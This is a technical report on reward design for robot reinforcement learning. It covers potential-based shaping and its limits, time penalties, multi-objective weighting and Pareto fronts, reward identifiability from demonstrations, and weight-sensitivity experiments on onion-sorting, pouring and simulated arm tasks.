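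| Behaviour from a placed onion | Direct terms, a = 1, p = 0 | Direct terms, a = 1, p = 3 | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still for ever | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Pick the onion up and hold it for ever | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Pick and place for ever | 10 | −5.8 | −1 |

The direct terms favour cycling or standing still, depending on p. The potential favours nothing, so the task reward decides.

A lap can earn a positive total reward under a potential. If Φ is −1 on the table instead of 1, a lap earns 0.19 and cycling for ever earns 1. Standing still now earns 0.1 per step, which also adds up to 1 with discounting, so the robot gains nothing by cycling instead. When rewards are discounted, the loop test therefore has to compare the loop with the robot's other options, not with zero. Bahrpeyma (2026) likewise points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that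 single steps around a cycle can earn positive shaping reward, but no policy can gain an advantage over another by looping.

### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary, in the sense that any other added term may make a worse policy look best unless the designer assumes something about the task. They did not prove that every other term does distort the task, as some readers assume.

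The rough reason is that if a term adds more reward along one route between two states than along another, someone could devise a task in which the route with less added reward is slightly better without the term, and the term would reverse the choice. A potential-based term can't do this, because the total reward it adds depends only on where the route starts and ends.

An engineer with one known task can sometimes use terms that are not potential-based, such as a penalty on PickAlreadyPlaced, without changing the best policy. If the best policy never re-picks an onion, the penalty doesn't change its score and can only lower the scores of other policies, so it stays best however large the penalty is. On a line where onions roll over and expose new blemishes, a second look might be worthwhile, and the same penalty could do harm.

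*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the original theorem by describing every change to the reward that preserves the best policies in a given task. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that in any non-trivial environment, some added terms preserve the best policies but cannot be written in their potential-based form. They also state that such a term must keep all the best actions tied and every other action worse. This condition is difficult to check because it requires knowing which actions are best, which the robot is still trying to learn.

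### A head start for the learner

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) explained precisely how a potential can help a learner that keeps a table of *Q-values*, even though it doesn't change the best policy. A Q-value estimates the total future reward for taking a given action in a given state, and the learner corrects it after every step.

If one such learner receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and another receives no shaping reward but starts with Q-values that are higher by Φ(s) in each state s, the same experiences lead both to make the same correction after every step. This is because the second learner's Q-values already include the potentials that the first receives as reward. The two learners' Q-values therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that compares only the gaps between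 actions' Q-values will choose alike for both. Most common rules work this way, including taking the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally a random one.

So a potential works like an initial guess about how good each state is, which the learner then corrects through experience. A good guess speeds up learning, but Wiewiora warns that a learner whose values start too low may need time exponential in the size of the task to find the goal even once.

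Even with a perfect potential, shaping can fail if the initial Q-values are too high or too low. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the true value of each state as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid. The best action in each state then earns a shaped reward of exactly zero, and every other action earns less. When all the Q-values started at 1 or −1, the learner still hadn't converged after 100,000 training steps. A learner that starts at 1 has to try every action before it can recognise the best one, while one that starts at −1 can keep repeating a poor action it tries first because that action looks like an improvement. Starting at zero worked much better, and a slightly pessimistic start worked better still.

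They also show that discounting can turn small steps forward into negative rewards. With γ = 0.99, a robot that moves from a potential of 10 to 10.05 receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 10.05 − 10, or about −0.05. From a potential of 10, it must gain more than about 0.1 in one step for the shaping reward to be positive. A robot that takes many small steps could therefore learn early in training that progress is bad, although the theorem would still hold.

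### Penalties for time

Engineers often subtract a small fixed amount from the reward at every step to make a robot hurry. In a task that never ends, this doesn't change which behaviour is best, because every behaviour receives the same penalty. Müller and Kudenko note that a constant reward c per step is equivalent to a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state.

By the same reasoning, replacing the onion robot's bonus for changing the state with a penalty for no-ops would not fix the problem. The bonus is the same as a constant payment of *a* per step, minus *a* for each no-op. The onions disappear after a fixed time whatever the robot does, so every policy collects the same total from the constant payment. Moving still earns *a* more per step than idling, so the cycle is as attractive as before.

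A constant per-step penalty can change the best behaviour when the robot can end the episode. Suppose a task takes ten steps and earns 5 on success, each step carries a penalty of k, and there is no discounting. Success scores 5 − 10k, while a robot that fails at step one, perhaps by knocking the object off the table, scores −k. Failing is therefore better when k exceeds 5/9, or about 0.56. At a penalty of 0.6, for example, failing scores −0.6 and succeeding scores −1. Discounting lowers the threshold, because the success reward comes at the end and most of the penalties come earlier. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is only about 0.35.

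These thresholds apply to a robot that always succeeds if it tries. A robot early in training that succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and uses all ten steps each time, earns 0.5 − 10k on average by trying. Quitting at once is better whenever k exceeds about 0.06. So a penalty that doesn't change the best policy can still teach a robot to give up before it has learned the task.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found both this problem and its opposite in adversarial imitation learning, where a classifier learns to tell the robot's steps from a demonstrator's and the robot earns reward when the classifier mistakes its steps for the demonstrator's. One common reward formula is never negative, so the robot gains by prolonging the episode, while another is never positive, so it gains by ending the episode.

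The worked example has two states and a goal, and the demonstrator goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. With the non-negative formula, the reward is about 0.3 for the first move, about 0.48 for the last, and about zero for going back from the second state to the first. At γ = 0.99, the demonstrator's route has a discounted return of 0.77, while a robot that goes back once and repeats the first move before finishing gets 1.06. The direct route would have the higher return only if the reward for the first move were less than 0.01.

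*DERAIL* (2020) tests for the problem with two small tasks in which the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or leave early. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased toward staying or leaving does well on one and badly on the other.

The effect also appears in larger tests. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with all-positive rewards ran to the time limit in every environment and failed to learn the task. All-negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In GoToDoor, where episodes could also end in other ways, all-negative rewards led to shorter episodes and a lower success rate. A designer who tests only in environments where episodes end on task completion could easily mistake the effect of an incentive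 to end episodes for skill at the task.

### When an episode ends

The proof above assumes that the run never ends. Real training runs stop, so the leftover term, γᵀΦ(s_T), doesn't vanish. It depends on where the robot ends up, and therefore on what the robot does.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two states where a run can end. The better one gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the worse one gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. From a state with zero potential, entering the better one yields a shaped reward of 100 + 10γ, and entering the worse one yields 1,000γ. The robot therefore prefers the worse ending whenever γ exceeds 10/99, which is true of practically every discount factor in use.

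Time limits cause the same problem, as *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) also notes. The effect is smaller in longer runs. At γ = 0.99, discounting reduces the last state's potential to about 37% of its value after 100 steps and to about 0.004% after 1,000.

Grześ shows that the problem is fixed by treating the potential as zero in whatever state a run ends, including one where time ran out. The last step then subtracts all the potential the robot had reached, however high, so the shaping terms again total −Φ(s₀).

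*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) argues against this fix, using a task that gives reward only at the goal. With zero potential at the end, every run that misses the goal has the same total, so an arm that carried a block to the rim of the tray scores no better than one that never moved. The paper's method therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end and gives up the guarantee. But the guarantee implies these equal totals, because all failures score the same in the original task too. The shaping terms still provide guidance at individual steps, and a learner that updates after each step can use it.

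Potentials that change during training preserve the best policy if each step uses the departure state's potential from when the robot left it and the arrival state's potential from when the robot reached it. Many learners, however, store old steps and reuse them. Bahrpeyma warns that if a program updates the arrival potential of a stored step but not the departure potential, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both restores the potential form, but the reward then changes slightly with each update, and the theorem doesn't cover how well a neural network learns under these changes.

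### Advice that doesn't come as a potential

Potentials are defined over states, while people often give advice about actions, such as "move right". Harutyunyan and colleagues show that converting this advice into potentials can lose it. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives that action a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, the difference in potential is zero (ignoring discounting), and the robot gets no added reward.

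Their solution was to let the expert write any reward, R†, as advice and have the robot learn a matching potential. A second value function Φ(s,a), which covers actions as well as states, learns from the negative of the advice. Once it has settled, it satisfies Φ(s,a) = −R†(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′) on average, so the shaping reward γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) equals the advice. They argued that the best policy would stay the same as long as Φ started at zero. On the grid, the "right or down" advice that had trapped the ordinary learner now made learning much faster. The method also did better than competing methods at balancing a pole on a moving cart.

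These two properties are hard to reconcile, because a shaping reward that ends up equal to the advice on average should distort the task just as the advice would. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the mistake. The cancellation leaves behind the *current* value of Φ(s,a), not its starting value. This remainder differs between actions, so it can change which action looks best. Setting Φ to zero at the start removes the remainder only for the first state and action that the robot visits.

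They confirmed this on a 2 × 2 grid with an "expert" who rewarded moves away from the goal. The 2015 method never settled on the best route, even with more exploration. The original tests missed the flaw because they used only good advice.

The correction is to add the current Φ back whenever the robot compares actions. With it, the robot found the best route despite the bad advice. But when the advice was good, the robot learned more slowly with the corrected method than with no advice. Φ keeps falling during training, so the program adds back a more negative value than the one it used earlier to compute the reward. This discourages the actions that the expert recommended.

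Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed keeping the advice out of the reward. Their method, PIES, learns a separate value for the advice and lets it influence the choice of action with a weight that fades from 1 to 0, after which only the task reward counts. PIES coped with bad advice and sped up learning with good advice. However, the best fading time depended on the quality of the advice. On the small grid, it was 50 episodes for the good expert and 5 for the bad one. A designer who already knew how good the advice was would have little need for protection against bad advice.

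Forbes and colleagues tried PIES and two potential-based methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are so rare that agents usually need an extra bonus for exploring. None of the three outperformed an agent that received the plain exploration bonus, although the plain bonus isn't guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour. One of the potential-based methods subtracts all the accumulated bonus at the last step of an episode, and episodes in this game are long. Their own method, ADOPS, did outperform the plain bonus. It adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would make a worse action look best or a best action look worse. ADOPS identifies these cases using the learner's own value estimates, so in practice its protection depends on how good those estimates are.

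### Terms that are meant to change the best policy

Many terms in a robot's reward are meant to change the best policy, although the discussion so far has treated such a change as damage. An engineer who penalises high torque or hard contact wants a different policy from the one that fills the tray fastest.

The block-sorting arm from the start of the report shows what would happen if the engineer insisted on invariance. Without the penalty for striking the table, the careful policy scores 36 and the hasty one 53. A large enough direct penalty reverses that order. A potential-based term, with zero potential at the end of each episode, would add the same amount to both scores, so the hasty policy would stay 17 points ahead however large the potential was. The term might change how the arm behaves early in training, but a fully trained arm would still hit the table.

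Invariance therefore suits terms that only help the robot learn to do the task, but not terms that restrict how it does the task. AvoidNoOp seems to be the first kind, since a good sorter has no separate reason to value motion. PickAlreadyPlaced partly corrects a problem that AvoidNoOp creates. A designer could try to replace both with a potential that rises as an onion goes from unjudged to inspected to sorted. That would guide the robot through each onion without rewarding cycles. However, it would also take back the reward when the robot turned to a new, unjudged onion, because the robot's state describes only the current onion.

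For the potential to reward progress through the whole batch, the state would need to include a count of finished onions. Ng and colleagues did the equivalent in a test task that Klassen describes. An agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and they added the flags already collected to its state so that the potential could depend on how many were left.

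## Theory: how weights on the same features select a policy

An engineer who decides that a penalty should change the best policy then has to choose how large to make it. With a linear reward, this is a geometry problem, and the results of the two onion-sorting experts are enough to work through most of it.

### Policies as points

A policy's expected score depends only on the weights and its feature counts, so an engineer could plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its feature counts. The weights define a direction in this space, and the best policy is the point farthest in that direction. Changing the weights turns the direction without moving the points.

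In the 2021 experiment, the expert who inspected onions one at a time binned 7 blemished onions and no good ones. The expert who rolled them binned 9 blemished and 4 good. If the reward has only two terms, +b for each blemished onion in the bin and −c for each good one, inspecting scores 7b and rolling scores 9b − 4c. Rolling therefore scores higher when the penalty for binning a good onion is less than half the reward for binning a blemished one (c < b/2).

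The robot's actual reward also has features that reward inspecting and rolling directly, and its onion features record how an onion looks to the robot, which can differ from the onion's true condition. Different weights on the full list can produce very different behaviour. For one simulated test, Arora and colleagues used the same features to add a deliberately useless third behaviour, in which the sorter keeps turning to new onions without inspecting any.

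Only the ratio of c to b matters in the two-term reward. Values of 1 and 0.4 give the same best policy as 100 and 40, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every policy's score by that number too. A reward with eight features therefore has only seven independent settings. (This is true of the best policy. A maximum-entropy policy becomes less random as the weights grow.)

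### Abrupt switching

When b is 1 and inspecting and rolling are the only options, rolling is best for every c below 0.5 and inspecting is best for every c above it. Raising c from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore doesn't change the best policy, and neither does raising it from 0.51 to 50. But raising c from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the best policy from rolling to inspecting, which reduces the number of good onions in the bin from 4 to 0 and the number of blemished ones from 9 to 7.

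The best score barely changes at the switch, from 7.04 at c = 0.49 to 7 at c = 0.51, so someone watching only the total reward would miss it. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) explains this with a graph. Plotted against a weight, each policy's score is a straight line, and the best score is the highest line at each weight. Because the policies have equal scores where their lines cross, the best score changes slope there but doesn't jump.

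A real robot has far more than two policies, so its steps from one behaviour to the next can be much smaller, but there are always steps if the problem has finitely many states and actions. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that if the robot may choose actions at random, the points it can reach form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and a finite number of corners. For almost any weights, the farthest point is a corner. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) plot this for a problem with two states and two actions in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. A wide range of weights leads to each corner, but a policy partway along an edge is best only at one exact setting, and the slightest error leads to a corner instead. With continuous actions such as joint torques, the surface can be curved, and the behaviour may then change gradually with the weights.

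Lu and colleagues smooth out the jumps by adding a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to the reward, such as a bonus for randomness. If the onion robot picks a technique for each batch and receives 0.1 times the entropy of that choice as a bonus, its best policy rolls 98% of the time at c = 0.4, 60% at 0.49, 40% at 0.51 and 2% at 0.6. The drawback is that the robot picks its technique partly by chance. The overall scale of the weights also matters now, because doubling b and c halves the relative effect of the bonus.

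Another response is to postpone choosing the weights. Roijers and colleagues describe methods that compute the best policy for every possible setting of the weights and then let a person pick one of the resulting behaviours. They argue that people find it much easier to choose between actual alternatives than to weigh the hypothetical trade-offs involved in setting weights in advance.

### A compromise that no weights select

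Suppose a third technique bins an average of 7.8 blemished onions and 2 good ones. The table gives the scores of all three techniques, with b still at 1.

| Cost of binning a good onion (c) | Inspecting (7 blemished, 0 good) | Compromise (7.8 blemished, 2 good) | Rolling (9 blemished, 4 good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 | 7.4 | **8.2** |
| 0.4 | 7 | 7 | **7.4** |
| 0.5 | **7** | 6.8 | **7** |
| 0.6 | **7** | 6.6 | 6.6 |
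| 0.8 | **7** | 6.2 | 5.8 |

The compromise beats inspecting only when c is below 0.4, and it beats rolling only when c is above 0.6. No value of c meets both conditions, so no setting of the weights selects it. On the plot, a straight line from inspecting to rolling passes through the point for 8 blemished and 2 good onions, and the compromise lies just inside that line. If the compromise binned 8.2 blemished onions instead of 7.8, it would lie outside the line and be the best of the three for every c between 0.4 and 0.6.

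The compromise removes more blemished onions than inspecting does and wastes fewer good ones than rolling does. Researchers call a policy *Pareto-optimal* if no available alternative does better on one count without doing worse on another, and they call the set of such policies the *Pareto front*. Where the front has a dent, no choice of weights gives the policies inside it the highest weighted sum. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) credits this result in reinforcement learning to Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the Limitations of Scalarisation for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning of Pareto Fronts*. Roijers and colleagues illustrate it with a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may well prefer the mixed site because it serves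 more clients, but if that site is poor enough, no pair of mineral prices makes it the most valuable.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested how many Pareto-optimal solutions a learner misses in practice. In their first task, a submarine on a grid trades the value of a treasure against the number of steps needed to reach it, and the ten Pareto-optimal solutions lie along an inward curve. They trained a learner with 11 pairs of weights, for 400,000 steps each. It found two solutions, the nearest treasure and the farthest. The other nine runs either repeated one of these or found nothing optimal. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps track of many trade-offs at once, found nine of the ten.

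The submarine example and the compromise technique both come from problems chosen to have a non-convex region in their Pareto fronts, and nobody has shown how often the fronts of real robot tasks have one. Weighted sums remain by far the most popular way to combine objectives, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

### Does tossing a coin solve it?

Lu and colleagues prove that if a policy may choose its actions at random, the set of reachable points is convex, and every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some choice of weights. They say researchers had believed the opposite for more than a decade.

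The two positions are compatible. If a robot tosses a coin before each run to choose between inspecting and rolling, it bins 8 blemished onions and 2 good ones on average. This beats the compromise, so the compromise is no longer Pareto-optimal once coin tosses are allowed. Alternating between the techniques gives the same average without randomness, as long as the robot remembers which one it used last.

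Even so, the weights don't give the designer much control over the mixture. At c = 0.5, inspecting, rolling and every mixture of them score 7, and at any other setting one of the pure techniques scores highest. Qiu and colleagues note this problem for any set of policies that share a flat edge. An ordinary learning algorithm that reaches the tie could return any of the tied policies.

A mixture may also be undesirable. The coin-tossing robot throws away an average of 2 good onions per run, but it does so by wasting 0 half the time and 4 the other half. If the buyer rejects any run that wastes more than 3, half the runs fail, while a compromise policy that reliably wastes 2 always passes. Roijers and colleagues give a more serious example, a policy that chooses a patient's treatment, where tossing a coin may be unethical whatever its average result.

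### Nonlinear scores and limits

Scoring the totals nonlinearly can select a policy inside a dent. *Tchebycheff scoring* measures how far each policy falls short of an ideal point on each count. For the onions, that point is 9 blemished and no good ones. Each shortfall is multiplied by a weight, and the robot tries to minimize the largest result. Inspecting falls short by 2 blemished onions, rolling by 4 good ones, and the compromise by 1.2 blemished and 2 good. With a weight of 1 on blemished onions and 0.5 on good ones, the largest result is 2 for inspecting, 2 for rolling and 1.2 for the compromise, so the compromise wins. If the first weight stays at 1, the compromise wins for any second weight between 0.3 and 1. Qiu and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal policy is best under some Tchebycheff weights, even without random choices.

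These scores can't simply be summed across time steps. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which the ideal is 3 units each of two goods, and the robot collects 3 of the first in one step and 3 of the second in the next. Over both steps it reaches the ideal, but scoring each step separately gives a shortfall of 3 both times. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the total is the sum of the step rewards, so they can't optimise such a score directly.

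The best action can also depend on what the robot has already collected. Peng, Tian and Fain, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, extend the usual optimality condition to include the time and the reward accumulated so far. An onion-sorting robot would have to count the good onions it had already binned, which enlarges the set of states and slows learning. Even tracking accumulated reward isn't always enough for simpler methods. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a learner that should save time as long as it meets a threshold on another objective. Because its actions had uncertain results, it settled on a policy that was, on average, worse than the intended one on at least one objective and no better on the other.

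Experimental results are mixed. In Shah and Jeewa's submarine task, Tchebycheff scoring found three of the ten solutions, one more than the weighted sum. In their second task, which had three objectives and a front of unknown shape, the weighted sum found more solutions than Tchebycheff (12 against 9 in their table, 14 against 11 in their text). *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports that a smoothed version handles dented fronts better than weighted sums do but still has trouble when the front also has gaps. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several nonlinear scores with PPO and describes how they failed in practice. One of them made the effective weight on each objective change between small batches of training data, which PPO's safeguard against large updates doesn't account for.

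The designer could instead set a limit, asking for as many blemished onions as possible with at most 2 good ones in the bin. The compromise is then the best of the three techniques, because rolling breaks the limit and inspecting removes fewer blemished onions. Roijers and colleagues stress that a constraint has absolute priority, so any policy that meets it ranks above any policy that doesn't. With a penalty, enough reward elsewhere can make up for exceeding the limit.

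If the limit applies to the average, tossing a coin between inspecting and rolling satisfies it and removes 8 blemished onions, more than the compromise. If the limit applies to every run, the coin toss breaks it half the time. Many methods enforce an average limit by adjusting a penalty weight during training. In this example, they would have to converge on c = 0.5, exactly where the behaviour switches, and would still need a way to decide how often to inspect and how often to roll.

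### Units and overlapping features

A feature's influence on the choice between two policies is its weight times the difference between the policies' counts of that feature. In the reward for the block-sorting arm, a delivered block has a weight of 10 and a unit of motor effort has a weight of −0.1. The hasty policy delivers 2 more blocks than the careful one and uses 30 more units of effort, so it gains 20 points from blocks and loses 3 from effort. The ratio of these contributions is about 7 to 1, although the ratio of the weights is 100 to 1.

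A feature's units can change which policy scores highest. If the engineer measured motor effort from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 and kept the same weight, effort would subtract 400 points from the careful policy's score and 700 from the hasty one's, so an arm that never moved would outscore both. *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2018) notes that choosing weights requires a good way to normalise the objectives. But normalising also involves a choice, because a feature's range depends on which policies the engineer measures. A robot early in training, for example, may use far more effort than it does later.

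Overlapping features make individual weights even harder to interpret. The 2021 onion list includes both BlemishedInBin and BlemishedNotOnTable, which equals 1 when an onion that looks blemished is anywhere but on the table. A blemished onion in the bin triggers both. Suppose each blemished onion spends one step in the gripper after inspection and one step in the bin. It then adds 1 to the BlemishedInBin count and 2 to the BlemishedNotOnTable count. The table shows three pairs of weights that all give 3 points per onion, ignoring discounting.

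| Weight on BlemishedInBin | Weight on BlemishedNotOnTable | Reward per onion binned promptly | Reward per step for holding a blemished onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | 3 | −1 |

The three rewards are the same for any sorter that bins blemished onions promptly, though someone who looked only at the second weight might conclude that the designer liked, disliked or didn't care about keeping those onions off the table. The rewards differ for a robot that holds on to a blemished onion, because the second pair of weights gives it a point on every step until it lets go.

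### What demonstrations can identify

An algorithm that learns weights from prompt sorters cannot choose between these three pairs. The same problem arises without any overlap. If an expert always rolls, and the only alternative is inspecting, the demonstrations show only that c is less than half of b in the two-term reward. The expert may be nearly indifferent to wasted onions or may mind them a good deal, and more demonstrations of rolling don't narrow this down.

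Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly how much about the reward function remains undetermined with unlimited data and a demonstrator who behaves just as the algorithm assumes. The table gives their main results.

| What the algorithm learns from | What it still can't determine |
|---|---|
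| A perfect demonstrator's choices in every state, including all equally good actions | Any change to the reward that leaves the same actions best |
| Only the runs of that demonstrator | The above, and almost everything about states the demonstrator never visits |
| The choices of a noisy demonstrator, who takes better actions more often, in every state | Potential-based terms, and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of one action |
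| Noisy comparisons between pieces of behaviour | Only the reward for steps that can't happen |

A noisy demonstrator reveals more than a perfect one because the frequency of each choice indicates how large the difference in reward is. Under a maximum-entropy model, for example, an expert who rolls in 73% of runs and inspects in the rest must value rolling about 1 point more than inspecting, so 2b − 4c is about 1. An expert who always rolls reveals only that the difference is positive. However, the estimate depends on an accurate model of the noise. If the expert sometimes inspects because a supervisor is watching, the algorithm will wrongly count those inspections as evidence about the value of inspecting onions.

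A short feature list also reduces the ambiguity, because most potential-based terms can't be written as a weighted sum of the eleven features on the 2021 onion list. But this assumes that the true reward can be written that way. If it can't, the algorithm can return a wrong reward with high confidence.

Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the robot works in exactly the same environment as the demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues show that trajectories from a perfect or suitably noisy demonstrator contain enough information to compute an optimal policy for that environment, even though they don't determine the reward.

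### When the surroundings change

Suppose one algorithm infers c = 0.1 from an expert who rolls and another infers c = 0.45, both with b = 1. Both rewards select rolling, so nobody can tell them apart by watching the robot. The farm then buys an arm fast enough to throw all 24 onions, 12 blemished and 12 good, into the bin. With c = 0.1, binning everything scores 10.8 and rolling scores 8.6, so the robot bins everything. With c = 0.45, the scores are 6.6 and 7.2, so it keeps rolling.

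In that example, a new policy became available, but Skalse and colleagues prove that a change in the odds of existing outcomes can also make a false reward lead to different behaviour from the true one. Suppose an onion dropped over the bin lands inside 90% of the time and bounces out 10% of the time. The true reward is 1 for landing inside and 0 for bouncing out, an average of 0.9. A false reward of 0 for landing inside and 9 for bouncing out has the same average, so it leads to the same behaviour, and no demonstration in this setting can rule it out. If the farm switches to a shallower bin from which half the onions bounce out, the true average falls to 0.5 and the false one rises to 4.5. Given a choice of bins, a robot with the false reward would therefore choose the shallow one.

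Their theorem generalises this example. If the odds differ between the training and the new surroundings, some reward that fits the training data perfectly can take any average value in the new ones. The theorem shows only that the data can't exclude such a reward, not that a learning algorithm will pick it.

The theorem also depends on a reward that can vary with the outcome of an action. The linear reward used for the onion robot depends only on the current state and the action, so it can't express the bin example in that form. A milder version of the problem can still occur, because an algorithm may learn a reward that contains a potential-based term averaged over the outcomes seen in training. This term cancels over a run only while the probabilities of those outcomes stay the same.

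Demonstrations from several settings can narrow the range of c, the penalty for a wasted onion. If the expert on the faster line had time to bin everything and still chose to roll, then 9 − 4c must be at least 12 − 12c, so c is at least 0.375. The original demonstrations limit c to at most 0.5, so together the two sets place it between 0.375 and 0.5.

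## Experiments that vary the weights

In theory, changing one weight can have no effect or can replace one behaviour with another. To test this with an actual learning algorithm, researchers keep the task and features fixed, change the weights and retrain the robot. If the behaviour changes in the same way across repeated training runs, the weights are the cause. Nobody reported such a test for the onion robot.

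### Pouring under 25 sets of weights

In *Robotic Skill Diversification via Active Mutation of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), van Buuren, Giglio and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pour liquid from a glass into a container standing on a scale. The reward is

R = e^(−t/w_t) · w_a·A − w_e·E

where A is accuracy (the mass of liquid in the container), t is the time spent so far, and E is effort, which comes from the joint torques. They kept the accuracy weight w_a fixed so that the arm always had some reason to pour, and tried five values each of w_t and w_e. For each of the 25 combinations they trained three policies and ran each policy ten times, which makes 75 policies and 750 test runs.

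Because w_t sits in an exponent, this isn't quite a weighted sum, and a larger w_t gives the arm less incentive to move quickly. The master's thesis behind the paper, van Buuren's *Exploring the Impact of PPO Cost Functions on Skill Mutation* (2025), lists time weights of 1, 13, 25, 37 and 49, and effort weights from 0 to 0.60 in steps of 0.15. A fast pour took about 5.5 seconds. If t is in seconds, the accuracy reward has by then shrunk to 0.4% of its full value when w_t is 1, but only to 66%, 80%, 86% and 89% at the other four settings. The five time weights are therefore one extreme setting and four fairly similar ones.

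In 16 of the 25 settings the arm poured, quickly in some and slowly in others. Five settings produced nothing usable, and the other four produced behaviour that van Buuren and colleagues present as new skills. In "rim cleaning", the arm pours onto the edge of the container, in "mixing" it shakes the glass as it pours, and in "watering" it swings the glass and splashes liquid over a wide area.

These names make the policies sound more successful than they were. The watering arm never filled the container to the target, and the rim-cleaning arm sometimes poured everything down the outside. Van Buuren and colleagues argue that such policies could be a useful start on some other task, which may be true, but they failed at the set task. The formula also does little to discourage them, because it has no term for spilled liquid. When the arm spills liquid on the table, it loses only the accuracy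 reward that the liquid would have earned in the container.

The researchers sorted the policies by watching them, and they left out any trial in which the arm was still pouring when time ran out. The thesis prints the label for every setting. Grouped by effort weight, the labels come out like this:

| Effort weight | Pouring only | Pouring plus another label | Mixing, rim cleaning or watering only | Nothing usable |
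|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

By this count, the arm pours in 15 settings, does something else in five and fails in five, whereas the researchers' totals are 16, four and five. They may have counted one of the mixing settings as a success, since shaking the glass sometimes fills the container.

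Three of the five failures are at the highest effort weight. If the failures had been spread over the grid at random, three or more would have been there only about 4% of the time, so a large effort penalty probably causes failure. The rest of the pattern is hard to interpret. Training failed consistently with an effort weight of 0.15 and a time weight of 25, one step from the baseline, while several settings further away led to successful pouring. Van Buuren suggests that the reward is especially sensitive in that region.

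The result could also be due to chance. If each training run at a setting has an even chance of failing, all three will fail one time in eight. Chance clearly played some part, because six settings have two labels, which van Buuren assigned when training runs with identical weights produced different behaviours. Oddly, no setting has both a pouring label and a failure label. Either the runs at each setting all failed or all succeeded, or a failed run got no label when the other runs at that setting succeeded.

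### Simulated arms that tolerate most weights

Two other studies from 2025 suggest that weights need much less careful tuning. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues trained more than 500 policies, mostly for a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The model is meant to predict how people will use an interface. In the main task, the arm faces four coloured buttons and has four seconds to press the one that matches a display. The reward has three separately weighted terms: a bonus for pressing the right button, a penalty for the fingertip's distance from it, and a penalty for effort.

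| Weight varied | Values tried | Result on the button task |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus, without an effort term | 0 to 100 | Every press succeeds from 0.5 upwards, though learning is slower with very large bonuses |
| Distance, without an effort term | 0.1 to 10 | Hardly any difference in success, with slower presses at some low weights |
| Effort | 0.05 to 20 | Success tends to fall from about 2 upwards, and above 10 most versions of the effort term prevent the arm from doing the task |

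Selder and colleagues say the distance weights span three orders of magnitude, but the values they list differ by a factor of 100. Either way, the contrast with the effort weight is large. They conclude that designers can choose weights from a fairly wide range and don't need to find one special set.

In their earlier study of only 60 policies, *What Makes a Model Breathe?*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) concluded that weights need a "sweetspot". Too much effort penalty restricted the arm to the nearest buttons or stopped it moving, and too little led to fumbled presses of the red button. The larger study found the same pattern, but a wider range of weights worked.

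The pouring arm looks so much more sensitive mostly because the two groups varied different kinds of weight. The bonus and the distance penalty reward almost the same behaviour, since an arm that goes straight to the right button does well on both, so changing their ratio has little effect. They conflict only once the finger is resting against the right button. The distance penalty is then almost zero, and pressing the button brings up a new target that may be further away. That would explain why a bonus of 0.25 was too small, and the arm approached the buttons but typically didn't press them.

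Effort conflicts with the task from the start, because an arm uses the least effort when it hangs still. In the version of the reward that Selder and colleagues used to test sensitivity, the distance penalty is (1 − e^(−10d))/10 at distance d, which never exceeds 0.1 per step. With a distance weight of 1, moving can therefore reduce the penalty by at most 0.1 per step until the arm first receives the bonus. With an effort weight of 10, moving increases the total reward only if the average effort stays below 0.01. If the arm can't keep its effort that low, it learns to stay still.

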